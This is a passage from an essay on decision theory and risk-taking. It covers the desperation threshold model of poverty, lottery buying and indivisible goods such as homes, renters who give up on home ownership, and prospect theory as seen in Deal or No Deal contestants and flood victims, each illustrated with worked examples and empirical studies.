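A household that is €700 short of the cost of basic needs should turn down a sure €600, because it would still be short, while the gamble has an even chance of covering the gap. A household €50 above that cost has little margin, and a small certain sum would widen it. A household €2,000 above is in no danger of falling short, so only the average payoff matters. The most cautious person in this model is someone who can just about pay the rent, rather than Marta or Colin.

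Under the model, people just above the threshold should be unusually cautious, people below it should gamble, and risk-taking should vary more among poor people than among rich ones, because a poor neighbourhood contains people on both sides of the threshold and a small bill can move someone across it. Gaining or losing a few hundred euros would hardly affect a rich household's choices.

### Do people behave this way?

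In almost all laboratory games, people take more risk when the safe option is likely to leave them short of what they need. In one of the experiments that Du Buisson de Courson reviews, Mishra and Lalumière (2010) had 115 Canadian students pick virtual apples and paid them $2 if they gathered enough to "survive the week". The more likely a tree with a steady yield was to leave the students short, the more often they chose one with a variable yield. But experimenters in such games tell people exactly where the threshold is, and missing it costs them a couple of dollars.

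Field studies have real thresholds but weaker controls. Kunreuther and Wright (1974) found that farmers in Bangladesh with large plots gave more of their land to jute, a risky cash crop, than farmers with middling plots did. The farmers with the smallest plots also planted a lot of it. Desperation could explain this, but so could the fact that cash crops often earned more on average. In a study of 87 people in Bogotá, Caballero (2010) set the threshold in advance by calculating the income each person needed to avoid malnutrition. Those just below it took more risks in gambles for real money. This is the right kind of test, but the sample was small.

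De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, looked for the same pattern in two rich countries. They used a monthly survey of 232 French and 240 British adults over a year. Each month, people made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum of €100 to €700. On average they took the gamble 2.3 times, while someone who went purely by the average payoff would have taken it three or four times.

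The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. The subjective measure combined three ratings of how likely people thought they were to become destitute, lose a suitable home or lose a suitable job. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.27).

Overall, people who found it easier to manage financially took more risks, as the Swedish savers did. To test whether this trend reversed among the people with the least, the researchers fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point. With felt resources, the lines formed the predicted V: risk-taking fell as people felt poorer, but within the lowest 3.9% of answers it rose about 19 times as steeply as it had fallen. With measured resources, there was no clear rise at the bottom. Smooth curves did not fit significantly better than a single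 straight line for either measure, so the evidence for the V comes only from felt resources and the two-line method.

The evidence for greater variation is stronger. Du Buisson de Courson counts how often people refused all seven gambles and how often they took more than four. Taking more than four means preferring a gamble to a sure sum larger than its average payoff.

| Group of answers | Took no gambles | Took more than four |
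|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5% by measured resources | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% by felt resources | 23.7% | 12.0% |
| Highest 5% by measured resources | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Highest 5% by felt resources | 15.5% | 4.7% |

Extreme caution was more common than extreme gambling in every group, including the poorest. The 12% of answers that look desperate amount to about 29 out of 243. Since each person could answer up to twelve times, a handful of people may have given most of those 29. The rise from 6.0% to 8.4% on the objective measure could easily be chance.

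Carelessness is an alternative explanation, because people who rush through a survey may give extreme answers to everything. The researchers checked this using questions about waiting for money. People who felt poorest were more likely than others to choose the immediate sum every time. If they had been answering carelessly, they should also have been more likely to wait every time, but they were not. Poorer people also did not contradict themselves more often. Causation could also run the other way, with bold people becoming poor after losing their bets and timid people missing chances to earn more. But individuals' answers changed a good deal from month to month, which counts against a fixed trait as the whole explanation.

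A harder problem is interpreting the subjective measure. Someone who expects to lose their home still has a lot to lose, so the model should predict caution unless they think the loss is almost certain. Panic with some other cause might also make people both fear destitution and gamble.

In *Living on the Edge*, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people with very low incomes in France about life near the threshold. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first, as the model predicts. Risky or antisocial acts such as cheating and stealing appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship in which people had no outside support. People may be reluctant to admit to theft in an interview, so it could be more common than the study found. But participants also described what they did instead, often turning to friends, family or public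 services. Du Buisson de Courson admits that he entirely missed the role of social support when he built the model, and he warns against forgetting how simplified it is.

If most people with low incomes can still meet their basic needs, any survey that fits a single line from poor to rich will mostly show their caution. That would make the model consistent with the Swedish savers and with most studies in rich countries, which find that poorer people take fewer risks. But the model can also fit a survey in which poor people take more risks, by placing them below the threshold. Du Buisson de Courson replies, correctly, that some results would count against it, such as no relationship at all or the most gambling in the middle of the income range. Still, a model with a movable threshold passes such tests too easily. Studies that fix the threshold beforehand, as Caballero did, are much more informative.

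### Crime as a gamble

Theft can bring in money quickly but can also lead to prison. The model therefore predicts that people who can't meet their basic needs will be more willing to steal, while those who can only just meet them will be especially unwilling. Both groups live in poor neighbourhoods, so most poor people could be more law-abiding than average even though most property crime happens where they live. Thefts by a desperate minority would then damage their neighbours' reputations.

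Some evidence fits the idea that people take more risks when they struggle to meet basic needs. McCarthy and Hagan (1992) found that hunger was the best predictor of theft among homeless young Canadians. Foley (2011) studied American cities that pay most welfare benefits at the start of the month and found that crimes committed for money increased as the month went on. Payment dates don't depend on anyone's character, so this is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor districts. Findings on attitudes to risk are less consistent. Akesaka and colleagues (2023) found that people in the United States and Japan were more willing to take risks shortly before payday, while Carvalho and colleagues (2016) found no such difference in two groups of Americans with fairly low incomes.

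The model may also explain why longer sentences seem to deter little crime, while a higher chance of being caught does deter it. Like Colin, someone in a desperate situation has little left to lose, so a longer sentence adds little to the threat.

This stretches the idea of a rock bottom. Losing another €100 plausibly makes no difference to someone who already can't afford food or rent, but a thief with no money can still lose their freedom, health or life. Making the wreck much worse raised Colin's break-even chance steeply, and the prospect of prison would do the same for a destitute person who dreaded it. Even for money, there is little evidence of a floor. Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges that research on well-being has not demonstrated one. Blasco (2023) found that in several European countries the number of necessities people lacked stopped rising once income fell below about half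 the median. He thinks this is because many people who report very low incomes are living on savings or family help.

### What a safety net changes

A safety net, such as unemployment benefit or a family that will take someone in, makes ordinary gambles more attractive by limiting how much a person can lose. Suppose a household that can just cover its basic needs has a utility of 60. Retraining for a new trade could raise it to 70, but failure would leave the household destitute at 10. Retraining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 50/60, or about 83%. If benefits guarantee the household a utility of at least 55, a chance of 5/15, or about 33%, is enough.

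The same benefits make theft less attractive. A destitute household at 12 that could reach 60 by stealing, or fall to 10 if sent to prison, breaks even at a 4% chance of success (2/50). Benefits raise its current life to 55 but don't improve the prison outcome, so it would then need a 90% chance (45/50).

The level of support a safety net provides is crucial. A bed in a night shelter also limits how much people can lose, but only once they can no longer meet their basic needs. People who depend on it can't lose much more and are still a long way from a decent life, which is the position in which the model predicts desperate gambles. Benefits that cover basic needs keep people from falling that far.

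Comparisons between countries give this limited support. Schroyen and Aarbu (2018) compared six countries and found that people in those with more extensive welfare provision chose riskier options in hypothetical gambles. Rudolph and Starke (2020) reviewed 41 studies of welfare and crime, of which 32 linked more generous provision to less crime. Countries differ in many other ways, so a trial of a guaranteed income in Manitoba, Canada, may be stronger evidence. It reduced both property crime and violent crime.

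### A long way above the threshold

Under the model, someone as secure as Marta can take small gambles but should be wary of large ones. By the formula above, a household €2,000 above the threshold breaks even on a coin flip that wins or loses €1,000. If losing would cost €2,700, the prize would have to be about €7,000 for the household to break even. The prize has to grow much more than the loss because losing would now leave the household €700 below the threshold, unable to cover its basic needs. The formula may still be too permissive, because it assumes that each extra euro above the threshold is worth as much as the one before. If extra money matters less to richer people, they should want better odds on any large bet.

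Du Buisson de Courson notes that as people's incomes rise, the income they consider necessary rises about half as fast. This means Marta may also be closer to her threshold than her income suggests, though she is still further from it than a poor person is from theirs.

A threshold above a secure life can also make gambling sensible. Houston and Rosenström give the example of an animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive the night and more to breed as well. Suppose survival alone is worth 5, survival with breeding is worth 7, and starving is worth 0. A steady food supply that guarantees survival but never allows breeding is worth 5. A moderate gamble that guarantees survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6. A bolder gamble, with an even chance of breeding or starving, is worth only 3.5. The secure animal should therefore gamble, but only with food it doesn't need to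 survive.

The energy-budget rule can reverse when a model includes causes of death other than starvation. Autzen describes a 1991 model by McNamara and colleagues in which an animal may die of such causes before it has bred. When food is plentiful enough for reserves to grow on average, an animal with low reserves should play safe to avoid starving. One with high reserves should choose the variable food, because it is in little danger of starving and may not live long enough to reach the breeding threshold by building reserves steadily. It should gamble more readily as its risk of dying from other causes rises.

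## Lottery players and renters who have given up on buying a home

Thresholds also exist well above the cost of basic needs. Economists call a home an indivisible good because half the price doesn't buy half of one, so a renter's savings may do little for them until they can cover a deposit. If a person can't get such a good by working and saving, a long shot may be worth taking even though their present life is comfortable.

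### One curve for insurance and lottery tickets

Insurers and lotteries both pay out less than they take in, so their average customer loses money, yet many people buy both. Friedman and Savage explained this in 1948 with a utility curve that is concave at low incomes, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. Someone with a low income insures their house because a fire would take them down the steepest part of the curve. They also buy a lottery ticket because the stake is small and the prize would carry them past the convex part.

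Friedman and Savage thought the convex stretch of the utility curve might mark the step from one social class to another. In their example, an unskilled worker turns down a fair bet that could at best make him one of the most prosperous unskilled workers, but eagerly accepts one that gives him a small chance of joining the middle class.

A good that can't be bought in parts, such as a home, has a similar effect. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their savings in thousands of dollars, and owning a home adds 12 points but requires a $100,000 deposit. A lottery ticket costs $1,000 and can win $100,000. The ticket would be a fair bet if it had a 1% chance of winning, but a lottery that pays back 70 cents on the dollar would offer a 0.7% chance.

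| Who is buying | Chance of winning that makes the ticket worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Renter with $49,000 | 0.6% |
| Homeowner with $49,000 in savings | 1.4% |
| Renter with $4,000 | 2.2% |

The renter with $49,000 should buy the lottery ticket even though it loses $300 on average. They should refuse a fair ticket with a $50,000 prize, because winning would still leave them $2,000 short of a deposit. They should also pay up to about $560 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40,000, although the average loss is only $400. The homeowner doesn't need the prize for a deposit. The poorer renter wants a home just as much, but the ticket would take a quarter of their savings.

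Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that Friedman and Savage's curve predicts bets that almost nobody makes. It implies that someone in the middle of the convex stretch should welcome a fair coin flip that leaves them either rich or poor, but people with middling incomes generally avoid such bets. It also implies that the rich never gamble. Markowitz instead tied the curve's bends to each person's customary wealth, so that utility is convex for modest gains above that level and concave for very large ones. On his account, poor and rich people can both like lottery tickets, and low customary wealth is not in itself a reason to gamble.

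Neither curve explains much by itself, because the theorists chose the shapes to fit the behaviour. In *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory*, Schilirò (2017) uses the 1948 paper to show how the theory of choice drew economics away from psychology.

In 1980, Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott raised the more practical objection that people who want something expensive can usually save or borrow for it, which costs much less than gambling. If the renter with $49,000 saves $10,000 a year, they will have the deposit in a little over five years without risking anything. Gambling on a long shot to buy an indivisible good therefore makes sense only when saving would take too long and nobody will lend.

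### Who buys lottery tickets, and why

Americans spend more than $100 billion a year on lottery tickets, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. An *Economist* analysis reported by Fortune (2024) found that the average adult in the poorest 1% of zip codes spends about $600 a year, almost 5% of their income, compared with $150, or 0.15%, in the richest 1%. Lotteries return roughly 70 cents in prizes for each dollar spent, so the average loss is about $180 a year in the poorest areas and $45 in the richest.

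The pattern may not hold among the poorest people. In Minnesota, the journalist Christopher Ingraham found that lottery spending drops sharply in the poorest 5% of zip codes, where the typical adult spends about $150 a year. That is still about four times the share of income spent in the richest areas. Ingraham suggests that people there have too little money to spare for tickets. The renter with $4,000 should refuse a ticket for the same reason.

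Entertainment is a reasonable explanation for why people play now and then. A $2 ticket costs about 60 cents on average after prizes, and the buyer gets to spend a few days imagining a different life. But heavy players account for much of the spending. CBS News cites a 2016 study for the Massachusetts lottery in which the top 10% of players accounted for about 40% of sales and reported spending nearly $200 a week on average. At the usual rate of return, they would lose about $3,000 a year. They could have saved that money, so habit or addiction seems a more likely explanation for their play than an inability to save.

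Buyers may also misjudge the odds of a jackpot, which are about 1 in 300 million. The renter with $49,000 has little reason to want such a ticket. Spending $2 lowers their utility by about 0.00014 points, so a jackpot would have to add more than 40,000 points to justify the purchase, and $300 million plus a home adds only about 550. Under Buchak's rule, a rational person can give the best result extra weight, but this renter would have to treat the chance as nearly 80 times its real size. Someone who gambled to buy a home would do better in a lottery with many prizes of $100,000. The popularity of giant jackpots suggests that people enjoy imagining a win or overestimate their chance of one.

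Neither explanation accounts for why poorer people spend more on the lottery, but a lack of other ways to get a large sum might. The Boston Fed's *The Scratch Ticket and the Numbers Game* examined lottery sales across Maine from 2010 to 2014 and found a strong link between unemployment and sales of tickets for draws. This fits the explanation, since losing a job makes it harder to save. But unemployed people also have more free time, and places with high unemployment differ from others in many ways.

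### When renters stop saving

According to *The housing crisis is also a crisis of hopelessness* (Ma, 2025), the median American home cost 3.57 times the median household income in 1984 and 5.81 times in 2022. In *"Giving Up"* (November 2025), the economists Seung Hyeong Lee and Younggeun Yoo study what renters do when saving no longer looks like a way to buy a home. They combine a model of people's lives with data on how renters and homeowners behave.

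In the life-cycle model, simulated people choose how much to spend, how hard to work and how much risk to take with their savings as they age. Lee and Yoo fit the model to American data and find that renters give up on buying a home when prices rise so far that saving from wages won't buy one in the foreseeable future.

A slightly faster rise in home prices can put a deposit out of a renter's reach. Suppose a renter starts with nothing, saves $8,000 a year without earning interest, and would need a deposit of $80,000 at today's prices. If home prices rise by 3% a year, the savings will cover the deposit after about 16 years. If prices rise by 5% a year, the savings will never cover it, peaking at about three quarters of the deposit after 20 years. A renter who expects prices to rise that fast may as well spend the $8,000 each year.

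The model projects that Americans born in the 1990s will reach retirement with a homeownership rate 9.6 percentage points below their parents' generation. Moneywise's *What happens when young Americans give up on owning a home* reports that 15% may already have given up by age 30.

Lee and Yoo suggest that renters who give up on buying a home might take more risks because they "may perceive they have less to lose" (quoted in Lake, 2025, *Gen Z is defiantly 'giving up' on ever owning a home*). A renter who is close to a deposit has to be careful, because a bad investment could delay the purchase by years, but someone with no plan to buy can ignore that danger. Lee and Yoo also describe cryptocurrency as a "last resort" for people who can't save enough to buy a home.

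Giving up on a home and gambling to afford one are different motives for taking risks. Giving up removes a reason for caution, but it gives a person no special use for a $100,000 win. Someone who buys cryptocurrency to get a home still hopes for one, and their motive is the indivisible-good argument for long shots. American households become homeowners at higher rates after withdrawing large sums from crypto accounts. That fits the second motive, though a windfall makes a home easier to buy whatever the reason for the bet.

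### What the data show about renters

Lee and Yoo's data include the transactions of more than 500,000 Americans, according to Newser's *The Cost of Giving Up on Home Ownership*. They compared renters with homeowners of similar net worth. Renters with less than about $300,000, roughly the median home price in the data, were more likely than owners to hold cryptocurrency, while renters above that level were about as likely as owners to hold it. DL News' *Young people are so poor that they're forced to invest in crypto* reports that the difference was largest between $50,000 and $300,000, and that discouraged renters spent roughly 10% more on credit cards than owners with the same net worth.

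Between 4% and 6% of the renters below $300,000 reported putting little effort into their work. That is about twice the rate among homeowners, but still so low that giving up on a home can't have made most of these renters stop trying at work.

If hopelessness about buying a home drives gambling, renters with less than $50,000 should gamble most, because they are furthest from buying one. DL News reports that they instead stop investing because they have no spare cash. This is plausible and resembles the dip in lottery spending in Minnesota, but it means that giving up can lead to risky investment only among people who still have money to invest. DL News also says that welfare programmes encourage risky bets by limiting how badly they can end. This protection does least for a renter with $200,000, who could lose most of it before qualifying for much help.

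### Does giving up cause the risk-taking?

In the model it does, because Lee and Yoo can change a simulated person's chance of buying a home and keep everything else the same. Real renters and owners differ in other ways, including age. In 2025, 44% of American adults under 30 rented and 24% owned a home, while 14% of those aged 60 or over rented and 83% owned (Federal Reserve, 2026). Cryptocurrency use also varies by age and sex. AIBM, an institute that studies boys and men, reports that nearly two in five American men aged 18 to 49 have used or invested in it, about two and a half times the rate among women of that age. Comparing people with the same net worth does not remove these differences.

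Owners and renters with the same net worth also differ in how much they can readily invest. An owner worth $200,000 may have nearly all of it in the house, while a renter worth $200,000 can move the money into cryptocurrency at any time. This could explain much of the difference in cryptocurrency ownership even if renters had not lost hope of buying a home. But richer renters can also move their money easily, and they hold cryptocurrency about as often as richer owners do, which favours Lee and Yoo's explanation. Causation could still run the other way if people who spend freely and lose money on risky investments never save a deposit.

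Polls give only a rough idea of which renters have lost hope of buying a home. In Gallup's 2025 and 2026 polls, 29% of Americans aged 18 to 34 who didn't own a home expected to buy one within five years, down from 57% in the polls that started in 2013. The rest would include someone who plans to buy in eight years. Lake cites a 2024 poll in which 46% of Generation Z agreed that they would never be able to afford "a home I really love", but a person could agree with that and still expect to buy a flat.

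Research on South Korea comes closer to testing the cause. *Gambling for Goals* (Arkolakis, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people take risks to reach large goals in life. According to a Korean news report, *You Can't Buy a Home by Saving* (Sim, 2026), its central finding was that people were more inclined to invest in cryptocurrency and other risky assets the harder they thought it was to reach goals such as a home or marriage through wages and savings. This comes closer to measuring hope than comparing renters by wealth does, but the result could still reflect a general dissatisfaction that makes people both gloomy and reckless.

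*Cuando comprar casa parece imposible, los jóvenes apuestan por las cripto* (Callejo, 2026) reports that the use of crypto apps also fell by 21% when people gained access to a home. A fixed taste for risk would not produce that drop. However, new owners may have sold their cryptocurrency to pay for the home, or have less to invest because of housing costs. Even if the whole drop comes from reaching the goal of a home, people must have some other motive for about four fifths of the app use.

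Expensive housing can also lead people to save harder instead of giving up. Waxman, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Tightening Belts to Buy a Home*, used card transactions from Chinese cities between 2011 and 2013 and found that a 10% rise in home prices reduced other spending by 9%. They think buyers saw housing as a good investment but could borrow little, so they had to save more. Lee and Yoo's model fits this result if most of those buyers still thought they could eventually buy a home. As with the threshold for basic needs, the explanation is convincing only if researchers can identify beforehand who still thinks so and who doesn't.

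### Helping the renters who are almost hopeful

Lee and Yoo propose a subsidy for young renters just below the point of giving up. They reason that a small grant may restore hope to a renter who is nearly able to save a deposit, and that the renter will then save more, work harder and take fewer risks. The same grant would still leave a home out of reach for someone much poorer. According to Marginal Revolution's *Some second-order effects of unaffordable housing*, the subsidy is estimated to improve welfare 3.2 times as much as an equal payment to everyone and 10.3 times as much as a payment to the poorest 10%.

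Those figures come from simulations and depend on the assumption that giving up on buying a home causes the other behaviour. If impatience leads people both to spend freely and to fail to buy homes, a grant will change their habits less. The finding that helping the poorest does so little good is also surprising, since an extra dollar normally matters most to people who have least. It would be a poor reason to cut support for people who can't meet their basic needs.

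In *Americans giving up on homeownership*, the housing analyst Kevin Erdmann (2025) doubts that prices are the main obstacle to buying a home. He points out that the mortgage payment on a median home fell from 32% to 19% of median income between 2006 and 2016, yet homeownership dropped by more than 5%. He blames the stricter lending rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Prices have risen a great deal since 2016, so they may matter more now. But a renter who can't get a mortgage can't buy a home with a deposit alone, whether the money comes from a subsidy or a lucky bet. They would need to win the full price of the home, which is much less likely than winning a deposit.

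## Game-show contestants and flood victims after a loss

A renter with $200,000 probably feels poor if they had $400,000 a year ago and rich if they had $100,000. Under expected utility theory, as economists usually apply it, the renter should make the same choice in both cases, because their wealth and options are the same. But people may respond to recent gains and losses as well as to how much they have now. If so, a bad year could make a secure person gamble like someone with far less.

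### Counting from a reference point

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now but can also be what they used to have or expected to get. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) sets out the later form of their account, prospect theory, which has three other main parts. Losses affect people more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, so people tend to play safe with gains and gamble to escape losses. And people usually give small chances too much weight, which makes both lottery tickets and insurance attractive, though they may also ignore a very small chance.

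Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of a gain of x as x^0.88 and the value of a loss of x as −2.25x^0.88. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) applies these formulas to a coin flip that pays €25,000 or €75,000.

| Reference point | How the person sees the coin flip | Equally good sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| €25,000 | Break even or gain €50,000 | €47,745 |
| €50,000 | Lose €25,000 or gain €25,000 | €44,169 |
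| €75,000 | Lose €50,000 or break even | €52,255 |

If all three people were offered €50,000 instead of the coin flip, the person in the top row would see a gain of €25,000 and take it. The person in the bottom row would see a loss of €25,000 and refuse, because by the formula, losing €50,000 is only 1.84 times as bad as losing €25,000. An even chance of losing €50,000 is therefore less bad than a certain loss of €25,000. The person in the middle row is the most cautious, because only they could end up either above or below their reference point, and loss aversion gives losses more weight than gains.

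### Refusing the banker

The television game *Deal or No Deal* tests this with large sums. In the Dutch version, 26 closed briefcases contain amounts from €0.01 to €5 million, and the contestant picks one to keep unopened. They then open six others, which shows them amounts their own case does not contain, and a "banker" offers a sure sum for their case. A contestant who refuses opens more cases and gets a new offer, for up to nine rounds. Offers usually start below 10% of the average remaining prize and rise to about 100%. Contestants can't learn anything from the offers about which prize is in their case.

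Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants from three countries. The average prize at the start was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €100,000 in the United States and €25,000 in Germany. The researchers counted contestants as unlucky if even a good next pick would leave their remaining prizes among the worst third for that round, and as lucky if even a bad pick would leave them among the best third.

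| Share of offers refused | After bad luck | After neither | After good luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 86% | 69% | 75% |
| Germany | 97% | 83% | 87% |
| United States | 92% | 82% | 86% |

Many of these refusals were easy because early offers are poor, so the later rounds are more informative. In the seventh round of the German show, the banker offered unlucky contestants an average of 107% of what their remaining prizes were worth, and in the eighth round 117%. They refused all 24 offers.

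A Dutch contestant called Frank turned down €75,000 and then opened the case containing €500,000, which cut his average remaining prize from about €102,000 to €2,508. Two rounds later he had two prizes left, €10 and €10,000. He refused a sure €6,000 and won €10.

The evidence on good luck is weaker. In the Dutch show, lucky contestants refused more offers than the middle group in the third and fourth rounds, but fewer in each of the next four. The overall figure does not show this reversal, although the numbers in each round are small.

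Unlucky contestants also play for less money, and people may care less about risk when the stakes are small. To separate the two explanations, Post and colleagues had 80 students play in a classroom with a host and an audience. Half played for an average prize of about €40 and half for about €400. If the amount of money mattered most, the second group should have been much more cautious, but both groups stopped at the same point on average. Earlier luck still made a large difference, as students judged the size of an offer against what they had hoped to win. With the smaller prizes, unlucky students accepted only 3% of offers, compared with 21% for the middle group.

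A version of prospect theory with a slowly adjusting reference point correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for expected utility. It had two more adjustable numbers, so some of the improvement was to be expected. Post and colleagues don't reject expected utility outright, because a utility curve that bends in unusual places and shifts with past results might predict the decisions equally well. They also cite Andersen and colleagues' study of the British show, which found no loss aversion.

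Contestants never risk their own money. Even Frank, who won less than he had expected, left €10 richer. The show is therefore good evidence that disappointment affects choices, but poor evidence of what people do when a gamble threatens the life they already have.

### The pull of breaking even

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that "a person who has not made peace with his losses" will take gambles he would otherwise refuse. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, tested how earlier results affect risk-taking, partly with real money. According to a later paper on the *effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, they found that people mostly took less risk after a loss, but were especially attracted to gambles that offered a chance to win the loss back.

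People who want to break even don't always make bolder bets. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* tracked individual bettors at horse races and found that they wanted to break even but also tended to play safe after losing. A loss can therefore lead people to take more risk or less, depending partly on whether the next gamble could win back what they lost.

### Either side of the flood line

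In January 2011, a flood in the Australian city of Brisbane stopped partway across many streets, ruining some houses and sparing others next door. In *Variation in risk seeking behaviour following large losses*, Page, Savage and Torgler (2014) used the flood line as a natural experiment. Eight or nine weeks after the flood, their assistants surveyed 220 homeowners near the line and rewarded them with a choice of $10 in cash or a $10 scratch card with a top prize of $500,000.

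Homeowners whose houses had flooded were about 50% more likely to take the card than those whose houses were just above the water. They expected their homes to have lost about $70,000 more in value than the unflooded ones. The two groups had similar incomes, ages, insurance and pre-flood house values. Few buyers could have chosen which side of the waterline to buy on, because the last serious flood, in 1974, rose about a metre higher.

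This is good evidence that the change in wealth mattered more than the level of wealth. House values varied so much that many flooded owners were still richer than neighbours whose houses stayed dry, and the average house value after the flood did not differ significantly between the two groups. A curve like Friedman and Savage's, which ties gambling to a particular range of wealth, therefore can't easily explain the result.

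Prospect theory can explain why flood victims would find the card more attractive. Suppose the card had a single prize of $70,000, so that a fair chance of winning would be 1 in 7,000. By the formulas above, someone who still counts from the value of their home before the flood should prefer the card to $10 if its chance of winning is better than about 1 in 7,950. A neighbour who has lost nothing would want a chance better than about 1 in 2,420. The first $10 of a gain feels valuable to the neighbour, but $10 makes little difference to someone who has lost $70,000. This calculation leaves out the extra weight people give to small chances, which would make the card more attractive to both.

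Flood victims may have chosen the scratch card for other reasons. Page and colleagues point out that the card's odds were unknown, and people may mind unknown odds less when they are facing losses. Low mood could also have played a part, as in the experiments on mood and gambling. The choice also involved only $10, so it doesn't show that someone would risk their home after a flood.

### Disasters that made people careful

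Floods and earthquakes, by contrast, seem to have made people in rural Indonesia less willing to take risks. Cameron and Shah (2015), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, offered about 1,550 villagers in East Java a choice of six gambles for real money. The safest paid a day's wage for certain, and the two riskiest paid twice that on average. About 17% of villagers chose one of the two riskiest, but the share was 7 percentage points lower where a flood or earthquake had struck in the previous three years.

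Cameron and Shah attribute this caution to fear of another disaster. Villagers who had been through a flood put the chance of one in the next year at 42.6%, compared with 12% for others. Someone who expects a flood may reasonably want to avoid extra risks, but these villagers greatly overestimated the danger, since the true figure was about 3%. The explanation works less well for earthquakes, because people who had lived through one put the chance of another at 18.2%, close to the 16.8% given by people who had not. Lost wealth doesn't seem to explain the caution. In a separate national survey, people who had been through more disasters were more cautious even after Cameron and Shah adjusted for earlier wealth and for the amount lost.

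Villagers struck by a disaster in the same year as the experiment were cautious too, so the Indonesians' caution probably didn't come from having had longer than the Australians to get used to their losses. Thaler and Johnson's exception may be a better explanation, because the scratch card could have paid for a ruined house, while the Indonesian gambles could win at most about four days' income. The losses also differed in size, and those in the national survey averaged only about 3% of household assets.

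Studies of other disasters have had mixed results. Page and colleagues describe one by Eckel and colleagues (2009), in which the first people to flee Hurricane Katrina in the United States were more willing to take risks than those who left later. The groups differed in other ways, and the study had no comparison group that the storm hadn't affected. Cameron and Shah found that victims were more cautious, and they cite several working papers from developing countries that found the same. A useful study would offer victims of the same disaster two gambles, only one of which could make up their losses.

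### Marta after a bad year

Suppose Marta's business has a bad year and her welfare falls from 85 to 70, which still leaves her much better off than Colin at 15. She can take a gamble that would restore her to 85 if she won. The table shows the chance of winning she would need, depending on how far she could fall and which life she measures gains and losses from. It applies Tversky and Kahneman's formulas to points of welfare, which is a stretch because they estimated the formulas from choices about money.

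| What losing would do | Expected utility | Counting from 70 | Counting from 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower her to 55 | 50% | 69% | 46% |
| Lower her to 10 | 80% | 88% | 76% |

If Marta has accepted her new position, loss aversion makes her more cautious than she would be if she maximized expected utility. If she still thinks of 85 as her proper place, she becomes slightly too bold. The change is large for the smaller gamble, but even in the second case she would want a 76% chance before risking the wreck. Prospect theory's curve bends too little to make her accept Colin's 5.6%, so a wild bet on her whole life would need another cause, such as overestimating her chances.

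A series of modest bets may be the greater danger. Marta stakes 15 points on a coin flip to get back to 85, loses, and drops to 55. Getting back now takes a 30-point stake, and by the same formula she is just as willing to make it. If she loses again, she is at 25. She has a one in four chance of losing both flips and ending up nearly as badly off as Colin, without ever having decided to risk her secure life all at once.

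In the desperation threshold model, a household that can't pay its rent gambles because a small gain would change its life. Marta's needs, by contrast, are met at 70, and the only thing special about 85 is that she used to be there.

### Is it a mistake to gamble after a loss?

The argument that it is a mistake starts with a second woman, who has just risen from 55 to 70 and faces the same gamble. If the two women's lives are equally good and their prospects are the same, it is hard to see why one should accept and the other refuse. Marta has already lost her 85, and declining the gamble would not mean losing it again.

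But the two lives may not be equally good, because someone who misses what they had is worse off than someone who never had it. If disappointment lowers the value of Marta's present life from 70 points to 60, the chance of success she needs to justify risking a wrecked life worth 10 falls from 80% to 67%. On this view, her reasoning is sound, and an outsider who counts only her income and health overlooks her disappointment.

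People suffer from losses that exist only in comparison with what they could have had. In *The Effect of Subjective Loss in Financial Risk Taking and Negative Emotion*, Mei, He and colleagues (2021) asked Chinese students to imagine an auction in which they either got a bargain or missed it. Those who missed it had lost no money, but they reported more regret and worse feelings, and said they were more likely to gamble. The final sample was only 72 students, and the gambling was hypothetical. Students who felt worse were no more inclined to gamble, which does not fit well with the idea that people gamble to relieve the pain.

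The weight a felt loss deserves depends largely on how long it lasts. If Marta's disappointment takes away 10 points for two of her remaining 40 years, it lowers the average by only half a point, and she should still want a 79% chance. A wreck could last all 40 years, and it would probably bring its own regret, making it worse than 10. Felt losses are real, but someone going through one can easily mistake a few bad months for a permanent condition.

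If Marta planned to stop after one lost bet, and would later be glad to have stopped, a second bet goes against her own calmer judgement. In *More skill, less bias?*, a study of online poker, Lambrecht (2023) reports that recent research traces the chasing of losses to this kind of inconsistency and finds that it can do serious harm beyond the money lost. Contestants on *Deal or No Deal* often said they would play just one more round, then kept playing.

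## Patients with controlled HIV offered a risky cure

Illness is also a loss, and some people would take large risks to undo it. HIV once killed most people who caught it, but patients who take antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying, can now expect to live almost as long as anyone else. They have to take the drugs for life. In *The Importance of Social Engagement in the Development of an HIV Cure*, Noorman, de Wit and colleagues (2023) count only five people cured, all with stem-cell transplants, which are too invasive and expensive for most patients.

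A patient on stable treatment who tries a dangerous cure therefore risks a nearly normal life for a somewhat better one. The break-even formula suggests only a small risk of death could be worth taking, but many patients say they would accept a large one.

### The standard gamble

Health researchers measure how bad an illness is with the standard gamble, in which they ask people what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Death has a utility of 0 and perfect health a utility of 1. If a patient would accept at most a 10% risk of death for a cure that restores perfect health, life with the illness has a utility of 0.9. If the patient would accept up to 40%, the utility is 0.6. The standard gamble is von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method with death as the worst outcome.

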